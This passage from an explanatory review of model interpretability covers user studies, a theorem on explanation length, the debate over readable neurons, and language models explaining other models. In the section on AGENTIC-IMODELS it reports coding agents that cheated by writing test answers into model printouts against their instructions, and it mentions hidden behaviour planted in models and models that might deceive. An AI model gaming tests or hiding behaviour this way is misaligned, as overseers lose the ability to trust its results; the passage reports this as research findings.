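The formula therefore predicts a rating of 3.9 for a curve with four peaks and valleys, 4.4 for one with six and 7.1 for one with 50. Each extra bend adds less effort than the one before. People rated each unlabeled curve separately, so the formula cannot predict how hard it is to understand a model with ten curves. In a preliminary analysis, more people misread values on curves that the formula rated as harder, which suggests that the ratings reflect more than personal taste.

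There is less evidence about curves that apply only under certain conditions, like the regional effects described earlier. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tested 25 people on such curves and, for comparison, on an additive model that includes pairs of features. Participants always saw the conditional curves first, after a warm-up, and did not see the two models on the same range of data sets. Any difference in scores could therefore come from practice or from the data.

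More detailed explanations don't always take more effort to use. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) measured mental demand and stress as people used breast cancer software with increasingly detailed explanations. It attributes an increase in one condition to the kind of information people received, which was harder to interpret and apply. People also don't always want the shortest explanation. In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) asked people to choose between explanations with three or six features for advertising and loan decisions. They found people would accept some complexity, but did not measure how well anyone understood the explanations.

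### Is there a break at four or seven?

If working memory set a strict limit on the size of a model that people can understand, performance should drop suddenly somewhere near four or seven items. None of these studies found such a drop:

| Study | Sizes compared | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | 2 and 8 features | Seeing the weights helped people guess predictions only with 2 |
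| Lage and colleagues | 2, 5 and 10 rules; 1, 3 and 5 new concepts | People took longer, with no clear change in accuracy |
| Slack and colleagues | 2, 3 and 5 features | Accuracy fell with more operations, but clearly only for trees |
| Rawshan and colleagues | 3 and 6 weights; trees with 2 and 3 levels | No significant difference |
| Kruschel and colleagues | Curves with different numbers of peaks and valleys | Effort rose, but more and more slowly |

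Most of these studies could not have detected a sudden limit. Comparing two features with eight cannot show whether performance dropped suddenly at four or at seven, or declined steadily. Lage and colleagues and Virgolin and colleagues fitted straight lines to their results, which would hide a sudden drop. Kruschel and colleagues had data on curves with many different numbers of bends, and effort rose fastest over the first few. A sudden limit would produce the opposite pattern, but people may find a curve tiring long before or after they stop understanding it.

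These experiments therefore give designers no reason to cap a model at exactly four or seven terms. To find out whether understanding drops sharply at a particular size, researchers could test the same people on linear models with every number of features from two to ten. They would also have to vary the number of interacting features separately, because the academics in the 2005 bar graph experiment failed when too many features interacted.

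### Who took the tests

Most participants were members of the public who spent less than an hour on the task. Slack and colleagues expected their survey to take 20 to 30 minutes, and participants in the main experiment by Rawshan and colleagues took 51 minutes on average. People who use a model at work for months might learn its weights or come to recognise common cases as chunks, but none of these studies followed anyone for that long. Experience does not solve every problem, though, because skilled participants in the study by Dervovic and colleagues still had trouble with small models.

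The made-up tasks also stopped people from using knowledge that might have helped them. An estate agent would probably not need a warning in red to notice a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In other cases, such knowledge could mislead people about what a model does.

On the other hand, the results may overstate how well ordinary users understand models. Lage and colleagues excluded more than half the people they recruited. Rawshan and colleagues excluded 300 people who failed a comprehension test, almost as many as they kept, and Kruschel and colleagues excluded 26 of 83 for misreading graphs. The models tested were also small. The largest linear model had eight features, whereas the pneumonia model in the previous section has 56 terms.

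### Testing whether people understand the whole model

Nearly all these experiments asked about one case at a time, and Slack and colleagues say they tested local interpretability. The results of these experiments still set a limit on simulatability, because someone who cannot work out a single prediction with the model in front of them cannot simulate the whole model. But a high score would not show that people understood the whole model, as the ten-level tree in the first section illustrates. People with low scores may still understand part of it, because they can make mistakes in arithmetic and still know which feature matters most.

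Some questions in the survey by Virgolin and colleagues came closer to testing global understanding. For formulas with one variable, people sometimes had to pick the graph that showed the formula's whole behaviour. However, the researchers combined these answers with the others, so their results do not show how well people did on this task.

A direct test would ask about the model's behaviour across all its inputs. For the apartment formula and the five apartments in the first section, it could include these questions:

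| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| How are the predictions distributed? | From 195 to 495 thousand, with an average of 329 thousand |
| Which feature changes the predictions more across these apartments? | Floor area, by up to 360 thousand, compared with 60 thousand for rooms |
| Does the effect of an extra room depend on the floor area? | No, it is always −15 thousand |
| Where might the model give a strange price? | For a single room of 130 square metres, which it prices at 555 thousand, more than a five-room apartment of the same size |

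To design their experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had to work out where the model would fail. They saw the large weight for bathrooms and used it to identify apartments the model would overprice. Their participants saw the same weight but had to judge one apartment after another, and nobody asked them where the model would fail.

Researchers could ask these questions with the formula in view and again from memory. They would also need a comparison group that saw only a list of apartments and predictions. If that group answered just as well, seeing the formula would not have helped. For models with interactions, researchers could also ask participants to tell apart two models with the same importance scores, like the pair described earlier.

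## Can a network with billions of parameters be explained as a whole?

The models in the experiments were tiny compared with a language model, which is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. A language model with 7 billion parameters now counts as small. Someone who read one of its parameters per second, day and night, would need about 222 years to finish.

A model's parameters and the program that runs them describe it completely. Anyone who has both can compute every prediction, but nobody can use them as an explanation. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) compares the amount of information in a model with what people can read and remember. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 28 billion bits. A person reading English nonstop at an average speed would take in about 4 billion bits a year, so reading that much text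 would take seven years. The record for memorising pi is 70,000 digits, or at most 233,000 bits, and the model is about 120,000 times as large.

A long description can have a short equivalent. For example, a few words are enough to describe a million repetitions of "01". But Suzuki and Wang proved a limit on how far anyone can shorten the description of a model that does a complicated task well.

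### A theorem about short explanations

The theorem relates three quantities. One is the Kolmogorov complexity of an output y given an input x, written C(y | x), which is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. It is low when y follows from x by a simple rule, such as copying.

Perplexity measures how badly a system predicts. If the system gives the correct output a probability of Q(y | x), its perplexity is 1/Q(y | x). A probability of one eighth gives a perplexity of 8, or 3 bits on a logarithmic scale.

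The third quantity is the length of a completely faithful explanation. Suzuki and Wang call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to compute the probability of every possible output to any desired precision. In words, the theorem is that log perplexity plus the length of such an explanation cannot be much less than the complexity of the correct output. For an explanation e with |e| characters of up to L bits each, the formula is:

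−log Q(y | x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

The constant c is the same for every system, input and output. The inequality also holds on average over all of a system's inputs and outputs.

A faithful explanation can be used to compress the correct output. Someone who has the explanation can compute the probability of each output and give likely outputs shorter codes, so an output with a probability of one eighth needs about 3 bits. The explanation and the code for the correct output together amount to a program that turns the input x into the correct output y, so their combined length is at least that of the shortest such program.

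A system could give the right phone number for any name in a town where the numbers are random. A random ten-digit number carries about 33 bits. If the system is nearly certain of every answer, its log perplexity is close to zero, so an explanation of one answer has to supply the 33 bits. If the input is instead a list of a million names and the output is all their numbers, an explanation of the whole system needs about 33 million bits, more than 140 times the memory record.

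A shorter explanation would require a simpler environment, worse performance or less faithfulness. The town could assign its numbers by a simple rule. The system could treat all numbers as equally likely, which is easy to explain but useless to callers. Or the explanation could leave out the numbers and describe only how the system looks them up. Suzuki and Wang call this a quadrilemma because a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness cannot all occur together.

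### How much does the theorem rule out?

The inequality is weak when applied to one input at a time. A program can always contain the whole output and print it, so C(y | x) is never much greater than the length of the output. The inequality therefore never requires much more than a page of explanation for a chatbot's one-page answer, and it requires almost none for a yes-or-no answer. Suzuki and Wang note that a global explanation must be at least about as long as any local one, but this is a weak constraint if the local ones can be short. The theorem becomes a serious obstacle when many inputs are combined, as in the list of a million names.

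Whether a network can be explained as a whole also depends on how complex its task is, and nobody can measure that for language. Suzuki and Wang accept that their measure of complexity has "little hope of being computable in practice". They hypothesize that no short program will ever write well, and their evidence is that programs did not write well until language models became large.

Suzuki and Wang use length in place of interpretability, which is difficult to define. They need only assume that people cannot interpret a very long explanation. A counterexample would have to be long without being repetitive, because a repetitive text has a short version, which the theorem rules out. The phone directory meets this condition. Nobody could memorise it, but people can understand it because each entry makes sense without the others. In Lipton's terms, great length rules out simulatability but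 not decomposability.

Complete faithfulness requires different explanations for two systems even if they differ only in the twentieth decimal place of one probability. Suzuki and Wang leave approximate explanations to future work, but their inequality also applies to a shorter explanation that still gives a probability for every output, because such an explanation describes a surrogate model. If the explanation of the phone system is 10 million bits too short, the surrogate must leave about 10 million bits of the answers unpredicted.

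The limit doesn't apply to explanations that don't try to predict every output. For example, the explanation "It looks up numbers by name and does nothing else" is short and true, and it would help someone decide what to use the system for. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the behaviour that matters for an application and advise regulators to assume that explanations will always be incomplete.

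### Questions about the whole model can be hard to compute

Even when the answer to a question about a model is short, a computer may need too long to find it. *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, the 2024 paper by Bassan, Amir and Katz, studies this problem for several questions, including which features are enough to determine a prediction. The local version of that question is to find the smallest set of feature values that guarantees one particular prediction, whatever values the other features take, while the global version is to find the smallest set of features that determines the prediction for every input.

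Suppose a lender approves a loan if 4a + 4b + c is at least 8, where each feature is 0 or 1. The value a = 0 alone guarantees a rejection, because 4b + c is at most 5. Finding a set of feature values that guarantees the decision is easy in a linear model, because a program can take the features in order of how much they contribute.

For the global question, a and b are enough. Feature c has a weight of 1 but never changes a decision, because a and b add up to 0, 4 or 8, and c would matter only at a total of 7. Checking this takes four combinations with three features but could take about a trillion with 41, and no known method is fast in every case when the weights are large numbers.

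Bassan and colleagues proved that, for linear models, finding the smallest set of features that is sufficient to determine all predictions (a global set) is harder than finding the smallest set for a single prediction, under standard assumptions about what computers can do efficiently. They found the opposite for decision trees and neural networks. The smallest global set is unique, because it consists of every feature that can ever change a prediction, so a program can check the features one by one. A single prediction may have many sufficient sets, and the program has to find the smallest. For neural networks, both problems are intractable in the worst case.

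*What Makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025), a later paper by Bassan and colleagues, examines models that combine several simpler ones. It shows that a program can efficiently explain a combination of a small number of decision trees, but that combining even a few linear models makes the problem intractable. Models that are easy to explain separately can therefore be hard to explain together.

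Questions that are easier for a computer to answer are not necessarily more useful to people. For example, almost every word can change some prediction of a language model, so a list of all the words that ever matter would include nearly the whole vocabulary.

### Dividing a network into readable parts

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain neural networks by studying their internal workings. Anthropic (2023) described the aim as reasoning about an entire network by breaking it into components that are easier to understand and learning how they interact. This resembles the staged explanations of Merry and colleagues, but with far more parts.

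The obvious parts of a network to study are its neurons, the simple units that make up its layers. But one neuron in an image network called InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers called such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping groups of neurons.

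A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to separate these concepts. It converts the activity of one layer, typically a list of thousands of numbers, into a much longer list in which nearly every number is zero, then approximately reconstructs the original activity from the longer list. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for activity in the longer list, much as the lasso penalises weights. Researchers call the entries of the longer list features, but here they are called learned features to distinguish them from input variables.

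In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million learned features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature was active for text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token (a word or piece of a word), and together these accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the layer's activity.

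The activity that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct can matter a great deal. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's activity with a reconstruction from the best autoencoders of the time usually left a language model predicting only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Replacing several layers at once could make the predictions even worse. Bushnaq added that papers tended to report the damage on a scale that made it look small.

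A list of parts also does not explain how they work together. A circuit is a group of connected parts that does a particular job. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) introduced attribution graphs, which show how learned features in different layers combine to produce one output. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph has a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" and from there to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

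Each graph covers one prompt. To draw it, the researchers replace the model's neurons with learned features and add the remaining errors back as unexplained nodes. They also hold attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, fixed as it was for that prompt, so the graph does not explain why the model attended to particular tokens. They reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In a smaller research model, a version built from 10 million learned features chose the same next token as the original in only about half of cases.

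To make the network itself simpler, OpenAI researchers trained small language models with nearly all weights fixed at zero, so each neuron had few connections. They describe the results in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). One model had to close quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task detects the opening mark, records whether it is single or double, and copies that information to the end of the text. It uses two neurons and a handful of other components, and it still works when the researchers remove the rest of the network.

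At the same level of general performance, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary ones. But the sparse models are far less capable than leading language models, and the researchers had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters. Understanding the circuit for quotation marks also explains only one of a model's many abilities.

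| Method | Parts | Behaviour reproduced | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder (Claude 3 Sonnet) | Up to 34 million learned features | At least 65% of the variance in a layer's activity | All inputs, one layer |
| Attribution graphs (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 30 million learned features, with a small selection in each graph | Satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts | One prompt |
| Sparse weights (small OpenAI models) | Two neurons and a few other components for quotation marks | Enough to do the task | One task |

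The third column cannot be used to rank the methods because its measures are too different. In the table, the explanations small enough to read cover one prompt or one task, while the autoencoder, which works for any input, has millions of parts.

### Are neurons readable after all?

Sparse autoencoders are worth training only if individual neurons are too hard to interpret directly. In 2026, several groups questioned whether neurons are that hard to interpret. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that describing a model's activity takes no more neurons than learned features, and traced circuits directly between neurons.

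In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped discover the neuron for cats and cars, but now thinks that he and others misread the early evidence. According to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he argues that this neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share.

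Cammarata blames the confusing neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 on flaws in the network's design and on weak tools. With improvements that designers have since made for other reasons, he found that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, a single neuron covered many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for specific cars. Even the smaller networks didn't mix unrelated things in one neuron.

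For language models, he counted a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, as two poles. In Qwen3-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters, he estimated that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job and another 7 percent have two related jobs. He did not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. Three years earlier, a project he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

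The new figure depends on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata sees this as one job that grew, but someone else could count two or three. The figure also depends on how much weak activity the count includes. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata calls the percentages preliminary and warns against relying on a single score.

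In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) tested more precisely whether neurons are useful units. They studied a model that sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' neuron activations to zero. The model's loss, its average log perplexity per token, rose by only 2.9 percent. Most neurons had a single role or one role that far outweighed the others, although some were genuinely polysemantic. Short descriptions of the neurons, written by AI agents, were enough to tell passages that activate a given neuron apart from random text with 95 percent accuracy.

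A neuron can also seem confusing because people look only at what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examines what each neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron responds to prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the Gospel of John. These topics have little in common, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or less of the sampled cases.

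Shone and Dunlap also found that a fact is usually spread over many neurons, so changing one neuron seldom makes the model get the fact wrong. But these neurons generally represent related concepts, so a person can still follow how the model recalls the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they found that neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviour that someone had hidden in a model through extra training.

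### What the critics say

The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about the word "understand". According to Newsroom America, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the essay stretches the meaning of "readable" too far.

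The most detailed reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons have to stay active on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 percent, the figure from Goodfire's experiment. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of this type, though by a factor of as little as 1.4.

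Goodfire's figure looks less impressive when more of the network is included. Tigges and colleagues did not count a group of neurons that is active for every token. When inneratom-ai included them, the share of neurons that stayed active under Goodfire's rule rose from about 8 percent to about 18 percent. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12 percent.

An average over ordinary text can also hide rare failures. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but recalls that people wanted to look inside language models because the models can behave in unexpected and harmful ways in new situations. If the weak activations matter for only one token in 1,000, removing them could ruin the predictions for all of those tokens and still raise the average loss very little.

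*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an early image network, principal components, which are combinations of many neurons, gave more complete and more understandable explanations than individual neurons did. This may not contradict Cammarata, who says that the design of some early networks made their neurons harder to read. But it does mean that people have to check whether neurons are the right parts to use in explaining each kind of network.

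Even if a language model's neurons were readable, other parts of the model, including attention, would remain unexplained. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects little superposition in the neurons, partly because it would cause too much interference, but does expect something like it in the residual stream, the shared list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. If so, a person who understands what a neuron adds to the stream might still struggle to work out what the stream contains.

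### Do a million readable parts make a readable whole?

The Gemma 3 figures allow a rough estimate of the reading involved. If 286,000 neurons are 21.5 percent of the total, the largest model has about 1.3 million. Describing both poles of each neuron in ten words apiece would take about 27 million words. At the reading speed that Suzuki and Wang use, reading them would take about 47 weeks of full-time work, far less than 222 years. But more than 50,000 poles would remain unexplained if the share were 2 to 4 percent, as in Qwen3-32B.

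The reader would also know only what each neuron does separately, not how the neurons combine. A network with 1.3 million neurons has nearly 900 billion pairs of them. Most pairs probably have no important connection, but someone would still have to identify the ones that do.

A hierarchy could reduce how much a person has to consider at once, as chunks do in memory. Suppose researchers put the neurons into groups of four, about as many items as Cowan thought a new chunk could combine, then put those groups into larger groups of four, and so on. After ten rounds, only two groups would remain. A reader could get from the top to any neuron by reading about 40 labels.

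A person could follow any one path without taking in the whole, as with the ten-level decision tree. But neurons on different paths act at the same time, unlike the questions in a tree. The largest Gemma 3 model needs hundreds of thousands of neurons for a single token, so the upper levels are useful only if each label can stand in for everything below it.

Cammarata's experiments give some reason to expect a natural hierarchy. If a small network has one neuron for cars and a larger network has many neurons for particular cars, the small network's neuron could serve as a label for the group. But some neurons fit in more than one place. If people group neurons by topic, the neuron that adds "John" belongs with both computer security and the Bible. If they group by output, it belongs with other names, but a label such as "names" would hide the difference between the neuron's two uses.

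Researchers could test a hierarchy by replacing each group with its summary and measuring how well the model still predicts. If each level kept 95 percent of the behaviour of the level below and the losses compounded, about 60 percent would remain after ten levels. None of the studies above tested a hierarchy like this on a whole language model.

Some of a model's content may not need a hierarchy. If many neurons store separate facts, like entries in a phone directory, a person could understand how the model looks facts up and consult individual neurons when necessary. Whatever the model does by combining many parts at once is harder to understand. No one knows how much of a language model works in each way, and that proportion matters more for global understanding than the percentage of neurons with one job.

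### How optimistic should we be?

Cammarata calls his improved InceptionV1 the first non-trivial neural network he feels he mostly understands. He thinks researchers can now study language models directly, neuron by neuron and circuit by circuit, with AI agents running the experiments. By contrast, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models, according to Newsroom America.

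The two views are closer than they look, because 90 percent refers to neurons with one main job and 0.01 percent refers to how the model works. Someone could know the main job of nearly every neuron and still be unable to explain how the model writes a proof. The 2026 studies are good evidence that many of the parts are readable, at least in the open models examined. Molnar's definition of global interpretability also requires knowing how the parts combine, and the studies provide much less evidence about that.

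People may also be able to learn new concepts from a network instead of fitting its parts to concepts they already have. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) describes a study in which Been Kim of Google DeepMind taught chess grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a chess-playing network. The grandmasters solved puzzles that used the ideas, with no explanation in words, and their performance improved. Their comments suggested they understood some of the reasoning behind AlphaZero's moves, but it was hard to tell how much.

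## Can an AI system read a model on a person's behalf?

If human memory is too small for most models, a person could ask a language model to read them, since it can refer back to a long text while it answers. Someone could ask how much a lift adds to the predicted price of a top-floor apartment and remember only the answer, even if the model's formula had hundreds of terms. Researchers have tried this with small models printed as text and with parts of neural networks. The approach is useful only if the answers are usually right and people can catch the wrong ones.

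### A reading test for language models

In *AGENTIC-IMODELS* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026), researchers measured how well a language model can answer questions about a trained model from a printout alone. Each test starts with invented data from a known function. In one example, the outcome is 3x₀ + 2x₁ plus random variation, and a third feature, x₂, has no effect. A program trains a model on the data and prints it. For ridge regression, a kind of linear regression that penalises large weights, the main line of the printout is:

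y = 2.98·x₀ + 1.97·x₁ + 0.03·x₂ + 0.01

The language model, GPT-4o in most of the experiments, gets the printout and one question. It cannot see the data or run the trained model. The answer counts as right if it is close enough to the correct value, and a model's score is the share of tests that the language model passes. There are 200 tests in six categories, illustrated here with questions about this equation:

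| Category | Tests | Example question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 32 | Which feature matters most? | x₀, if all three vary equally |
| Point simulation | 43 | What is the prediction when x₀ is 2 and the others are 0? | 5.97 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 32 | How much does the prediction change if x₀ rises by 1? | 2.98 |
| Counterfactual reasoning | 28 | With the others at 0, which x₀ gives a prediction of 8.50? | 2.85 |
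| Structural understanding | 28 | Can a person compute a prediction in ten operations or fewer? | Yes, in six |
| Complex functions | 37 | What does a model with curves, thresholds or interactions predict? | Does not apply to this equation |

In the published example, the language model passed three tests on this equation but failed a counterfactual one. The equation contains all the information needed, but the reader has to work backwards, subtracting 0.01 from the target and dividing by 2.98. Singh and colleagues point out that a decision tree makes such questions easier because its possible predictions appear at the ends of its branches.

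Across all the models in the study, pass rates were very low for some kinds of question. The language model identified the single feature with no effect in only 7 percent of cases. It passed 19 percent of tests about a change of several units and 24 percent of counterfactual tests on models with an intercept. But small differences between questions changed the pass rate a great deal. The language model passed an earlier test about features with negligible effects 87 percent of the time. It also did much worse at predicting the output of linear models with two to four features (29 percent) than with seven to nine (90 percent). Each of the low figures comes from only three tests, so they are weak evidence of how a model's size affects the reader.

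### Redesigning models for the reader

Singh and colleagues then had coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs, invent models that are both accurate and easy for a language model to read. An agent rewrote the program that trains and prints a model, measured its accuracy on 65 data sets and its score on 43 of the tests, and tried again. Nine runs produced 467 new models. The researchers kept the other 157 tests back to check whether the improvements were real. In this table, a rank of 0 would mean the most accurate model on every data set, and 1 the least accurate:

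| Model | Average rank for accuracy | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, a tabular foundation model | 0.16 | 17% |
| HingeEBM (new) | 0.19 | 71% |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline (new) | 0.36 | 80% |
| HingeGAM (new) | 0.49 | 78% |
| Ordinary linear regression | Between 0.60 and 0.82 | 69% |

HingeEBM is nearly as accurate as TabPFN, and the language model passed more than four times as many tests on it. The agents often achieved this by limiting the length of the printout. For example, they capped the depth of a tree or the number of features, or printed a single weight in place of a nearly straight curve.

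Some agents cheated by writing the test answers into several models' printouts, which their instructions prohibited. These models scored well on the 43 tests the agents could see and much worse on the others.

The high scores have another weakness, because the printout can leave out part of the model. HingeEBM prints a linear equation, but it can also contain a second model that corrects the equation's errors and does not appear in the text. Singh and colleagues give an example in which x₂ adds 1.5 per unit above zero and only 0.3 per unit below. HingeEBM printed:

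y = 1.9688·x₀ + 0.5194·x₁ + 1.5351·x₂ − 0.1190

When x₂ is −2 and the other features are 0, the printed equation gives about −3.2, but the true value is −0.6. The model's prediction should be much closer to the true value, because the hidden part captures the change of slope. A person or a language model that read only the text would think x₂ matters five times as much below zero as it does. The printout is also headed "Ridge Regression", which is not how HingeEBM works.

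At least four of the ten new models that Singh and colleagues highlight, including the highest-scoring one, print something simpler than what they use to predict. Their printouts are therefore surrogates, and Rudin's objection to surrogates applies. The tests may understate the problem because they use simple invented functions, which leave little for the unprinted part of a model to correct.

The new models helped AI agents analyse data. The BLADE benchmark has 13 data sets, each with a research question and an analysis by experts. Singh and colleagues gave four agents access to ten of the new models, and GPT-4o scored their analyses from 1 to 10 against the experts'. The weakest agent's average rose from 4.36 to 7.52 (73 percent), and the strongest agent's rose from 8.09 to 8.73 (8 percent). Pointing the agents to existing packages of interpretable models made little difference. On data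 about mortgage lending, where the printed weights showed a small effect of gender, the weakest agent's score rose from 4.6 to 8.6. However, GPT-4o had also been the reader while the agents designed the models, so some of the gain could reflect what it tends to score highly.

### Describing the parts of a network

A language model has too many parameters to print and read, so researchers use AI to describe its neurons or learned features one at a time. According to *Circuit Insights* (2025), most of this work builds on a method that Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023, when they used GPT-4 to describe neurons in the much smaller GPT-2.

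A program runs the network on a large collection of text and records the passages where a neuron is most active. A language model reads these passages and writes a short description, typically 10 to 20 tokens long, according to *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). To score the description, a language model uses it to predict how active the neuron will be on each token of other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

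Cheaper methods give the language model a simpler task. In detection, it predicts whether a passage activates the feature at all. In fuzzing, it classifies whether the marked words in a passage fit the description. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that detection with open models cut costs about 150-fold. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), describing and scoring 540 features cost about 50 dollars, of which 45 was for scoring.

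The descriptions are fluent, but their scores are low. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined 400 neurons from the largest version of GPT-2. GPT-4's predictions from its own descriptions had an average correlation of only 0.16 with the neurons' real activity. A commercial model called Jev reached 0.33 in a test that used new passages and learned features from a smaller GPT-2. The correlation fell to 0.01 when Chen gave Jev descriptions of the wrong features, so the descriptions do carry information, but a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about 11 percent of the variance in activity.

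Fuzzing scores are higher, but Chen found that a program could beat them without reading any descriptions. In stored tests of GPT-2 features, language models were right 84 percent of the time, averaged over passages where the feature was active and passages where it was not. A rule that only counted the marked words was right 97 percent of the time. The software had marked an average of 3.6 words in the inactive passages and 1.9 in the active ones. The rule required information about how many marks the inactive passages had, but a version without it still scored 90 percent on new features.

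A high fuzzing score is therefore not enough to show that a description is good. But the language models probably did not use this shortcut. When Chen changed the marks so that counting them was useless, the only original scorer that could be retested got almost the same score as before.

Chen's low correlations are compatible with the 95 percent accuracy that Tigges and colleagues reported for AI-written descriptions, because recognising the right kind of passage is much easier than predicting activity on every token. Someone who reads the descriptions learns roughly what each part responds to, but not enough to predict what the network will do.

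AI agents can also run experiments on a network. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 and had it explain parts of six circuits that researchers had already analysed. For each part, the agent proposed hypotheses, tested them by changing the network's inputs or internal activity, and revised its explanation. Its explanations often matched the published ones, but so did those of a language model that only read a fixed set of results. Some of the agent's explanations may also have come from its training data, since Claude showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published analyses.

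The published explanations were not always right either. Researchers had labelled one part as attending to the previous token, but in 150 other texts it attended most strongly to that token only 42 percent of the time. Haklay and colleagues propose checking descriptions against the network instead, by testing whether parts with similar descriptions can replace one another. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), the best of four newer models correctly labelled the function of 79 percent of parts, and no model was best at everything.

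### Learning from the model in conversation

A person who questions a reader may not know what to ask. In the apartment example, someone who asks what a lift is worth may get an average and never learn that the value depends on the floor. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a language model should take the initiative and explain itself over several turns, as a teacher would. It would track what the user already knows and adapt its explanations, so that the user gradually learns to anticipate its behaviour.

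One of their imagined examples extends the study in which grandmasters learned ideas from AlphaZero. A conversational version of AlphaZero would find out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, then choose puzzles just beyond their current ability. Researchers could then test whether the player recognised the new idea in unfamiliar positions or had become a stronger player.

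Kim and colleagues accept that a conversation can miss important behaviour and depends on the model's cooperation. They think inspecting the network directly may be safer for models that might deceive people. Even a cooperative model often can't accurately explain its own behaviour. Kim and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. Researchers would change a model's internal activity while the model explains the effects, then compare its explanation with the changes they made.

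Some evidence suggests that a model's own explanations help people predict it. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), people saw a language model's answer to a yes-or-no question, then guessed the model's answer to a related question. Their accuracy improved when they guessed again after reading the model's explanation of its original answer, though a second attempt might have helped by itself. The researchers also tested two language models as guessers. The weaker one gained about 31 percentage points from the explanations and the stronger one about 15, because it had predicted more answers correctly without them.

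These were single explanations of single answers, not conversations about a whole model. *InterroLang* (2023) tested a system that explains a model through dialogue, but only six people took part in its prediction test, and four of them had written the paper.

### Can people trust the reader?

Anyone who relies on a language model to explain a smaller model has to trust a system that is even harder to understand. The explanation may be fluent but wrong, and people who need it can't find the error by reading the smaller model themselves.

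Many answers are easy to check without understanding either model. If the reader answers that x₀ should be 2.85 to give a prediction of 8.50, the user can enter 2.85 into the trained model and see whether it predicts 8.50. The printed equation is not a reliable substitute because it may differ from the trained model, as it does for HingeEBM. A general claim, such as that a feature never matters, is harder to check. One counterexample refutes it, but successful trials prove it only if they cover every case.

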